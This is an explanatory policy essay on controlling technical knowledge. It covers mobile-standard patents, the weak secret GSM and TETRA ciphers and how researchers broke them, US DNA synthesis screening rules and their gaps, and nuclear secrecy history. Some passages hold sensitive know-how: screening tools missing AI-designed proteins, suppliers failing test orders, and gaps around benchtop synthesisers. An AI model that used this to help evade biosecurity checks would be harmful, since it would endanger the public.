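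ETSI leaves companies to negotiate licence terms, including price, and takes no position on how to interpret its own policy, so courts have had to interpret it. Many academics and officials think that a company that has made a FRAND promise cannot ask a judge to halt a competitor's sales. Mossoff (2023), in *Patent Injunctions and the FRAND Commitment*, argues that ETSI's policy contains no such ban. The EU's Court of Justice took a middle position in 2015, in a case between the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. It ruled that a patent owner may seek an order to stop sales, but must first warn the manufacturer and make a specific FRAND offer. In 2020 Britain's Supreme Court upheld an order that would bar Huawei from selling infringing phones in Britain unless it took a worldwide licence on terms the courts had set.

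### Motorola and Qualcomm

The FRAND system grew out of a fight over GSM. In 1988 the European operators began ordering equipment, and their contracts required suppliers to license essential patents for free within Europe and on FRAND terms elsewhere. Motorola, an American company with little business in Europe, refused. *Patenting and Voluntary Standards* (Iversen, 2001) reports that Motorola claimed between two dozen and 30 essential patents, three times as many as its nearest rival. Motorola also accused the operators of acting as a cartel, and the accusation had some merit, since together they were the only buyers in Europe.

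The operators' position was weak because manufacturers had to follow the GSM standard to sell in Europe, and doing so would infringe Motorola's patents. The operators did not get the free licences. Motorola instead exchanged patents with Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel in separate deals, and in 1996 those five companies had about 85 percent of the GSM equipment market. According to ETSI (2004), its members needed more than five years of discussion to agree on a patent policy.

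As Iversen points out, royalties did not make GSM as a whole too expensive to spread, but a company without patents to exchange still faced a cost that the five leaders largely avoided. Bekkers and West (2006), in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*, compared the claims on GSM and its successor, UMTS, six years after the first stable version of each.

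| | GSM | UMTS |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of patents claimed as essential | 23 | 73, including owners of GSM patents that the newer phones also needed |
| Patents claimed | 140 | 1,227 |
| Estimated total royalty | 0–13 percent | 20 percent |
| Owners that made no equipment | None | Several |

Four companies (Nokia, Ericsson, Qualcomm and InterDigital) made more than 70 percent of the UMTS claims. If all 73 owners wanted to make phones, each might need a licence from every other owner, which would involve 2,628 pairs of companies. A patent pool, which sells many owners' licences in one contract, could have reduced the paperwork, but only seven of the 73 joined the one for UMTS.

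Owners decide for themselves which patents to declare essential to a standard. Bekkers and West cite a study that judged only about a fifth of a sample of 3G patents to be essential. *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims* found that a company's involvement in setting the WCDMA standard predicted its claims of essential patents better than the technical value of its inventions. Engineers on the committee can steer a standard toward methods their employers own, or patent methods they expect the committee to choose.

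Qualcomm sold its network business to Ericsson in 1999 and its phone business soon afterwards, and from then on earned its money from chips and licences. It typically charged phone makers about 5 percent of a phone's price, or $15 on a $300 phone, whether or not the phone contained a Qualcomm chip. Manufacturers with many patents could bargain this down, but they could no longer threaten to sue over Qualcomm's phones because it had stopped making them.

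Qualcomm also refused to sell chips to companies that had not first licensed its patents. The US Federal Trade Commission sued over this in 2017 and won at trial, but lost on appeal in 2020. Anyone could read the 3G standard, and Qualcomm did not own it, but its patents on technology the standard required let it charge almost every phone maker in the world.

### The ciphers that stayed secret

GSM's designers published how a phone finds a transmitter and how a call passes from one transmitter to the next, but they gave the ciphers only to manufacturers and operators who agreed to keep them confidential. Spy agencies also influenced the strength of the ciphers. Jan Arild Audestad, a Norwegian engineer on the project, told the newspaper *Aftenposten* in 2014 that the designers first proposed a 128-bit key and that British officials pressed for a much weaker one. The final key was 64 bits long.

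GSM's main cipher, A5/1, keeps a 64-bit state in three registers of 19, 22 and 23 bits. At each step, it compares one bit from each register and shifts the registers whose bit matches the majority by one place. It then combines the last bit of each register into a stream that masks the digitised speech. A weaker version, A5/2, went to countries that Western governments did not want to have A5/1.

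An outline of A5/1 leaked in 1994. In 1999 Marc Briceno, working with the Berkeley researchers Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, recovered A5/1 and A5/2 in full from an ordinary phone. The group broke A5/2 almost at once and found that early networks set ten bits of every key to zero. Other researchers soon published faster attacks on A5/1, and in 2009 the German engineer Karsten Nohl and a group of volunteers released tables that let people break it with inexpensive equipment.

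Researchers later uncovered more secret ciphers in networks built to ETSI standards, and some were weaker than their stated key lengths implied. The table lists two of these alongside GSM's.

| Cipher | Purpose | Stated key | Effective key | Outsiders learned the full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | GSM calls | 64 bits | 54 bits in early networks | 1999 |
| A5/2 | GSM calls, export version | 64 bits | About 16 bits | 1999 |
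| GEA-1 | Early mobile data | 64 bits | 40 bits | 2021 |
| TEA1 | TETRA radio, export version | 80 bits | 32 bits | 2023 |

TETRA is the ETSI radio standard that police forces, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. Three researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue extracted its ciphers from a second-hand radio. In July 2023 they disclosed that TEA1, the version for general export, shortens its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which lets an eavesdropper find the key in minutes on ordinary equipment. They found no such reduction in TEA2, which ETSI reserves for European emergency services. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said export rules had determined the cipher's strength. That October its TETRA committee voted to publish the algorithms.

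Secrecy kept most outsiders from studying GSM's ciphers for about ten years, and TETRA's for more than 20. During that time, government agencies that knew of a weakness could exploit it with little fear that buyers would find out. Even a weak cipher stopped hobbyists from listening to calls with cheap radio scanners, as they had on analogue networks, but a published cipher would have done that equally well.

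These weaknesses harmed customers, most of whom never knew about them. An electricity company could not tell that its radio's 80-bit key was effectively only 32 bits, so it had no reason to replace the radio. The weaker GSM cipher, A5/2, also exposed some users of the stronger A5/1, because phones supported both and used the same key for each. In 2003 Israeli researchers showed that an attacker could switch a phone to A5/2, recover the key and then decrypt calls recorded under A5/1. The FREAK attack later exploited old export ciphers in browsers in a similar way. Manufacturers had to remove A5/2 from new phones, and the 3G designers published their main cipher for anyone to examine.

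### Huawei in the standards bodies

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei, the largest maker of mobile network equipment, to its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to send it controlled goods, software or technology. Engineers share technical information when they discuss a standard, and lawyers disagreed about whether an American who explained a proposal to a Huawei engineer was exporting technology. Some American companies told their engineers to say less in standards meetings or stay away, while Huawei's engineers could still participate as before.

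American export controls generally exempt published information, and this exemption protected standards groups that worked in the open. 3GPP, the partnership that has written mobile standards since the third generation, posts its papers online and continued to work with Huawei. The engineers' society IEEE, which sets the Wi-Fi standards, barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers but lifted the ban within days. In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let American companies share certain technology with Huawei without a licence in order to develop standards. In 2022 it extended this permission to cover other companies on its export restriction list.

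The listing did not affect Huawei's patents. By most counts Huawei had declared more patents for fifth-generation (5G) networks than any other company, and in 2021 it announced it would charge phone makers up to $2.50 a phone for them. Britain had ordered its operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, but it still uses a standard that contains Huawei's inventions.

### Open RAN in 2026

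Excluding Huawei left many operators with two main suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. The radio access network, or RAN, consists of the radios on the masts and the computers that process their signals. 3GPP's standards specify how a phone communicates with this equipment, but each manufacturer traditionally designed its own link between the radio and the computer, so an operator had to buy both from the same company. In 2018 AT&T, China Mobile and three other operators founded the O-RAN Alliance to publish a common specification for that link. Congress later provided $1.5 billion to support equipment built to such specifications, hoping to create alternatives to Huawei.

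The alliance had Chinese members of its own, and in 2021 Nokia briefly suspended its work there because some of them were on the Entity List. Nokia returned after the alliance changed its procedures.

Rakuten in Japan and 1&1 in Germany have built national networks this way. Dish's network was the main example in the United States, but in 2025 its owner, EchoStar, agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX and to move its customers onto AT&T's network. AT&T signed a contract with Ericsson in 2023, worth up to $14 billion, and aimed to carry 70 percent of its wireless traffic on "open-capable" equipment by late 2026. Open-capable equipment can work with another company's radios, but operators do not have to buy any, and most still get their radios and computers from one manufacturer.

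## Gene synthesis: public sequences and screened orders

Anyone could read the GSM specifications, but selling a phone built to them required patent licences. Biology also combines open information with a closed step, in this case a service. DNA stores instructions in four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The order of the letters is called a sequence, and scientists post sequences in public databases. One of these, GenBank, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs, includes the sequences of viruses that have killed millions of people.

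A genetic sequence is only text, but laboratory work requires physical DNA, which gene synthesis companies make to order. The customer submits the sequence through a website, and the company builds the molecule, checks it and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, produce enzymes and study diseases. The ingredients are ordinary laboratory chemicals, unlike enriched uranium, so a government cannot easily control the technology by controlling its materials, but a company can refuse an order. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe the step from digital sequence to physical DNA as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse.

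Companies began checking orders voluntarily. As late as 2023, according to the review *Safety by design*, no government required them to.

### From poliovirus to an industry protocol

In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. Other biologists were not very surprised, because the sequence had been public since 1981. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) that the work changed the policy debate because the scientists had not needed any live virus. One of the three, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant the work as a warning.

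The 1918 influenza virus raised the same problem in October 2005, when American government scientists published the last parts of its sequence and described a virus they had reconstructed from it. The 1918 pandemic had killed about 50 million people. Before publication, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had the papers reviewed by a new advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board agreed unanimously that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, later wrote that he would have published even if the board had voted the other way, unless the government had classified the work.

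Two weeks after publication, the government added the reconstructed virus to its list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that nobody in the United States may hold without federal permission, but the sequence remained public. The reconstruction showed that controlling samples of a virus was no longer enough. Mehta and Hopkins cite it as evidence that people could get around existing safeguards, but government scientists did the work in a high-containment laboratory and did not bypass any safeguards.

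Some companies were already checking their orders. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested Blackwatch, a program that compared each order with the genomes of select agents without sending the customer's design to an outside database.

Companies also had legal reasons to check orders. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the harmless relative used as a smallpox vaccine, and companies feared that filling an ordinary order might be a felony. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London.

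That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices and lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the group depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

The companies nearly settled on a weaker standard in 2009. A mostly German trade association had drafted a code under which software would check each order and experts would examine anything suspicious. The experts were expensive, and DNA prices were falling. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed an automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics pointed out that many companies already met a higher standard, and by September the two had withdrawn the idea. In November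 they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept the human experts.

GeneArt and DNA2.0 backed down even though no law forced them to. Every company knew that a disaster traced to one supplier's DNA would damage the whole industry's sales, and the critics could make their case in public.

### What screening involves

Screening covers both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms, and if it resembles part of a regulated pathogen or toxin, an expert reviews it. The expert can approve or refuse the order, or ask for more information. Dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with ordinary ones, so the software sometimes flags harmless orders.

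The company confirms the customer's name, address and institution, and checks the customer against government lists of people and organisations it may not supply. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* describes a stricter IGSC rule for genes from regulated pathogens, which members supply only to government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and companies that can demonstrate legitimate research. Members also keep their screening records for eight years.

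HHS issued its own guidance in October 2010, after three years of work by several agencies. It was voluntary and closely resembled the IGSC protocol. Officials preferred guidance to a law because they could update it as the science changed and it did not require a new regulator. Some companies complained that the guidance set a lower standard than the one they already followed. It covered only double-stranded DNA, the form in which companies sell whole genes.

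The revised guidance of October 2023 extended screening to all types of synthetic DNA and RNA, and to sequences as short as 50 letters, down from 200. It also asked companies to look beyond regulated pathogens for any "sequence of concern", meaning one that contributes to an organism's ability to cause disease or produce a toxin. For the first time, it gave responsibilities to resellers, research institutions and makers of synthesis machines.

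Companies wanted the government to supply a list of such sequences, but it would have been hard to compile. A 2010 National Academies study had concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. In 2023 HHS still acknowledged that a complete database might not exist. Some commenters also warned that a public list would guide people looking for dangerous sequences.

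SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT in 2019, encrypts both the customer's order and its own list of hazards before comparing them, so neither side learns the other's secrets. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) argue that bad actors should not be able to tell from public information which suppliers might let an order through. DNA screening still depends partly on secrecy about how it is done, whereas a modern cipher is designed to stay secure even if everything except the key is public.

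Expert review is a large part of the cost of screening. Suppose ten of every 1,000 orders need a closer look, and each takes an expert two hours at $75 an hour. The reviews cost $1,500, or $1.50 per order across all 1,000. The table applies that figure to three products, using rough prices for the early 2000s and the early 2020s.

| Product | Price | Review cost as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
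| Gene of 1,500 letters at $4 a letter (early 2000s) | $6,000 | 0.03 percent |
| The same gene at 8 cents a letter (early 2020s) | $120 | 1.3 percent |
| Short strand | $10 | 15 percent |

Suppliers told HHS much the same in 2020, when it asked for comments on the old guidance. They said screening had become a markedly larger share of the cost of making short strands, because the price of DNA had fallen but the cost of employing experts had not.

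The share of the market that is unscreened is uncertain. The IGSC has long estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That estimate comes from the industry and covers genes but not short strands. Some companies outside the consortium also screen. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones were inconsistent. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

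### The H5N1 papers

The 1918 papers had easily passed the advisory board's review, but in 2011 the board tried for the first time to keep part of a scientific result from publication.

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. NIH had paid for both projects. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

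In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but HHS relayed the request, and both journals delayed publication while the government looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know which changes to watch for in wild viruses. Opponents feared deliberate misuse, as well as accidents as more laboratories tried to repeat the work.

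The government never built a system for sharing the details selectively. American export rules exempted research intended for open publication, so the removed sections would probably have lost the exemption, and officials doubted they could withhold the text from freedom of information requests. Fouchier had already discussed the results at a conference in Malta. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened 22 people, mostly influenza specialists, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

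The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and members had heard more about the benefits to public health. Michael Osterholm, who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged a one-sided meeting.

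Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. European law required a licence to export technology for producing certain pathogens, and Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export. Daniel Bernstein had faced a similar demand over an encryption paper in the 1990s. Fouchier at first threatened to submit the paper without a licence, then applied under protest and received one within days. *Science* published the paper in June 2012, seven weeks after *Nature* published Kawaoka's.

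Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government, rejecting the argument that the paper fell under the exemption for basic research. In 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside because Fouchier had received the licence and no longer had a stake in the outcome. The appeals court did not decide whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

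American officials had more success influencing research before scientists wrote it up. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review the risky biological research they were funding. From 2014 to 2017 it stopped paying for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It didn't need a court case or a journal's cooperation to do this, because nobody has a right to a research grant.

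### From guidance to funding conditions

The US government eventually used grants to make DNA screening compulsory for some buyers. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, had pointed out that federally funded scientists made up a very large share of American DNA customers, so most companies would have a strong reason to screen if those scientists could buy only from companies that did. California adopted a version of this idea in 2022 by requiring its state university system to write a policy for buying from suppliers with safeguards.

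President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a national version. The resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that stated, publicly or on request, that they followed its rules, but nobody checked these statements. The order had also told two agencies to develop standards and tests for screening, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

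The framework's requirements were to take effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed another order that required a stronger replacement by August and a strategy by November for covering buyers without federal funds. Epstein and colleagues write that this order rescinded the framework, but according to the HHS web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, agencies would "revise or replace" it. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they did not know which rules applied, or whether the 2023 guidance was still in force.

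The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Once fully in force, it will also replace the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance, according to an explainer of the same name by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What suppliers do | Who checks |
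|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody; voluntary | Screen customers and double-stranded DNA | Nobody |
| 2023 guidance | Nobody; voluntary | Also screen other DNA and RNA, and look for hazards from unregulated organisms | Nobody |
| 2024 framework | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Declare that they screen | Suppliers themselves |
| 2026 policy | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, fully from October 2027 | Send every order of 50 letters or more to a verified screening service | NIST tests the services; HHS lists approved suppliers |

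The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the penalties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and may be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a reason to supervise their staff's purchases. Screening services must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

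The policy does not apply to companies and individuals who use their own money. Suppliers that have some customers covered by the policy may decide to screen everyone, but those that have none have little reason to pay for screening. A later president can also change the policy without Congress. NIST has to write standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening services, all "subject to the availability of funding".

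### Congress, Britain and the European Union

A law could cover the private buyers. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, wherever the company is based. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to update them at least every two years. Auditors would check suppliers and send them test orders at random times. Violations could cost an individual up to $500,000 and a company up to $750,000.

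The bill also tries to avoid delaying ordinary research. Suppliers could offer faster reviews to universities with good records and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. They could also report possibly dangerous orders to a shared system without exposing customers' private data.

A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

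Some of the companies that the Senate bill would regulate support it, including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, according to Senator Cotton's office. They already pay for screening, and a universal rule would remove their disadvantage against suppliers that do not. It would also give them some protection from liability. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might influence the rules in their own favour. Mehta and Hopkins hope that cheap outside screening services and public standards will let small suppliers comply without building their own systems.

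AI companies have joined the campaign, since the fear that AI could help someone misuse biology is also a reason to keep model weights closed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organise an open letter in June whose signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to its paper *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

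Britain's voluntary screening guidance, published in October 2024, asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and update the information every 18 months. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. New Zealand's government also proposed compulsory screening, but the bill stalled because it would also loosen the country's rules on genetic modification, a controversial change there.

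### Cheaper DNA and uneven screening

As DNA gets cheaper, screening becomes a larger share of a supplier's costs and more customers place orders. A rule that applies to all suppliers reduces the temptation to skip the checks to save money, but it doesn't reduce the number of experts needed, which better software could do. SecureDNA set out to automate the whole process, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation founded in 2024, also provides a free screening program.

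Suppliers that do screen vary in how well they do it. In May 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of the 38 companies they tested had supplied DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus that, in their view, should have raised an alarm. Twelve of those companies belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from people connected to prominent MIT laboratories, and said that its members had screened them correctly. The test therefore doesn't show how the companies would have treated a stranger. Another 2024 study, based on interviews with 18 companies, found wide differences in their methods and attributed them to the lack of standardised oversight.

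In October 2025 a paper in *Science* reported that some screening tools could miss proteins designed with AI. The researchers worked with the developers to update the tools.

Foreign suppliers are less of a problem for DNA rules than they were for the encryption controls of the 1990s, because the DNA policy restricts American buyers rather than American sellers. A foreign supplier that does not screen therefore loses American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 percent of world synthetic DNA purchases. They think American requirements could reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because companies would adopt them to keep access to that market. China has no national screening policy, but BGI and Tsingke, two of its major suppliers, take part in the IGSC. American requirements would not influence a supplier with no American customers in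 this way.

Specialists also disagree about how much protection screening provides. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that considers new requirements largely for show, because universities already supervise their laboratories, and another that fears AI will give many more people the skills to cause a pandemic. Some sceptics argue that practical laboratory experience, which is hard to get from written descriptions, is a bigger obstacle than obtaining DNA. That argument has weakened as AI systems have become better at giving expert advice, though advice is not the same as practice. Screening also cannot stop someone who gets a pathogen in another way. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has supported screening since the 2010 guidance, but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

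### Machines in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA from a digital file in the customer's own laboratory, so researchers do not have to wait for a delivery and no supplier sees the order. Selling a machine instead of a synthesis service leaves the company with much less control after the sale.

The 2023 guidance asked manufacturers to sell these machines only to legitimate customers, build screening into them and keep records of their use. Commenters on the draft had questioned how a manufacturer could track a machine throughout its life, especially after its first owner sold it.

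The 2026 policy is meant to restore the outside check. New machines that federally funded laboratories buy must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Apple controls the iPhone in much the same way, by requiring a certificate for every program. The check depends on the machine's security, so the manufacturer has to protect the machine from its users as well as from outsiders.

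*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*, gives several experts' reactions to the policy. Esvelt welcomed it, saying it would make DNA harder to misuse, but objected that it covers only federally funded researchers. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Gronvall was concerned that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to.

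## Nuclear weapons: secret designs and controlled materials

Unlike synthetic DNA, a nuclear weapon needs ingredients that a government can restrict. It needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country has to build large industrial plants to make either one. The United States has tried to control both the designs and the materials. Outsiders stole or worked out many of the designs, but 81 years after Hiroshima only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

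### Secret from birth

The secrecy began with American physicists, who agreed in April 1940 to stop publishing work that might help Germany build a bomb. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the field's leading physicists had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) recounts the episode as part of an inquiry into how far the government could suppress private research.

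In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill for a peacetime Atomic Energy Commission, and its first draft favoured the free exchange of basic science. Then news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and senators rewrote the bill. The resulting *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissile material and using it for power, except what the Commission chose to release. A court could impose the death penalty on someone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States.

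Normally an official has to decide that a document is secret. Nuclear information needed no such decision, so it was apparently secret from its creation, even if a private citizen worked it out at home. It became known as "born secret" or "born classified", though the Act uses neither phrase. The historian Alex Wellerstein says only that the law "was open to the interpretation" (*Restricted Data*, 2021, quoted in Physics World). In 1947 the Attorney General thought Congress had probably meant to cover private work and suggested an amendment to remove any doubt, but no amendment followed.

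The senators did not expect the secrets to last. They wrote that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over". Five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for one (Yusuf, 2009, *Predicting Proliferation*). Spies had passed Soviet scientists much of the American design.

Some American officials had wanted to control materials instead. In March 1946 the State Department published a plan to put the dangerous stages of nuclear production under an international authority. Wellerstein emphasises in *Liminal 1946* (2013), on the blog Restricted Data, that this approach was explicitly not about secrecy. The Soviet Union would not accept the version the United States presented to the United Nations that June. However, the Act made the government the owner of all fissile material in the United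 States.

### Atoms for Peace

By late 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union had both tested bombs, and American companies wanted to build power reactors. In his Atoms for Peace speech that December, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries use nuclear energy under the supervision of an international agency. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let American companies see restricted data about reactors if they followed security rules, and made it easier to share civil technology with friendly governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to both promote and inspect civil nuclear energy.

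Reactors produce plutonium, so a country that received one for research also received part of what it needed for a weapon. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for inspections. In 1974 India exploded a device that contained plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

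In 1960, several American companies asked to develop centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Commission feared that centrifuges would let countries enrich uranium in small plants that were easy to hide. But companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so a refusal would have held back only the Americans. The Commission's staff proposed applying its secrecy rules to every American company working on centrifuges, even one that had never seen government data, but American law could not impose those rules on the European companies.

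### The Nth Country Experiment

Officials called whichever country would get the bomb next the "Nth country". In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether such a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. It assigned the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had no experience with weapons and could use only public sources.

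According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the physicists and their supervising committee could communicate only in writing, so that nobody's surprised expression could give away an answer. The team finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Dobson and Selden briefed officials around the country on the design before a Livermore weapons expert told them it would have produced an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

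The result shows that secrecy could not keep a basic design from capable people, although nobody tried to build this one. The physicists were also unusually capable. James Frank, who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. They could have their calculations run on the laboratory's computers. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s did not. Frank added that most technical people considered understanding much harder to transfer than blueprints.

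The experiment also assumed that the imaginary country already had the factories and the plutonium. The report named plutonium as the major expense and estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. So a country might need only three people to design a weapon but hundreds to produce the plutonium.

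The Energy Department still withholds most of the two main reports, including the list of public sources that the physicists used. Withholding the list makes some sense, because knowing which sources to read would save the next reader much of the work.

### *United States v. Progressive*

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Energy Department to check the accuracy of an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist without a security clearance who said all his information came from unclassified sources. The department replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

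On March 26, 1979, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the article in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* The order was a prior restraint, like the licensing rules for encryption source code that Daniel Bernstein later challenged, and Warren believed it was the first of its kind against an American publication. The government argued that scattered public facts could become secret when someone put them together. Warren agreed that the article contained important concepts he could not find in public sources, although he accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb without a large, sophisticated industry. He worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one sooner. He also reasoned that a nuclear war would be irreversible, whereas a later court could correct a mistake about press freedom.

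Other people then published the information. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to identify public sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The government dropped its case after another newspaper published a letter by private researcher Charles Hansen that disclosed the secret. *The Progressive* published its article in November 1979.

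The government had also confirmed the article's accuracy by trying to suppress it. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown stated under oath that Morland had correctly described the basic principles. Officials usually avoided this by answering "no comment" because, as Wellerstein explains on Restricted Data (2015), they knew that telling outsiders they had found a secret would reveal the secret.

The Energy Department nevertheless told Congress that the law had worked, because the judge had enforced it. Pressed by a congressman, one of its lawyers conceded that the threat of the law might matter more than the law itself. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional, and the rule remains in force. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) reports that the government last used it against privately produced information in 2001.

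### Inspecting the materials

Missing plutonium shows up in accounting records, but nobody can count the copies of a weapon design. Enrichment and plutonium plants are expensive, take years to build and usually depend on specialised equipment from abroad. Other governments therefore have time to notice them and physical objects to track, which is why some people who want to control AI focus on its chips.

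The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, known as safeguards. In return they receive access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament.

Under safeguards, a country declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. The figures never match perfectly, because no one can measure everything in a large plant exactly. A greater weakness is that inspectors long concentrated on declared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while its declared sites passed inspection, and the IAEA learned the programme's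 extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Additional Protocol, introduced in 1997, lets inspectors visit other places and take environmental samples, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

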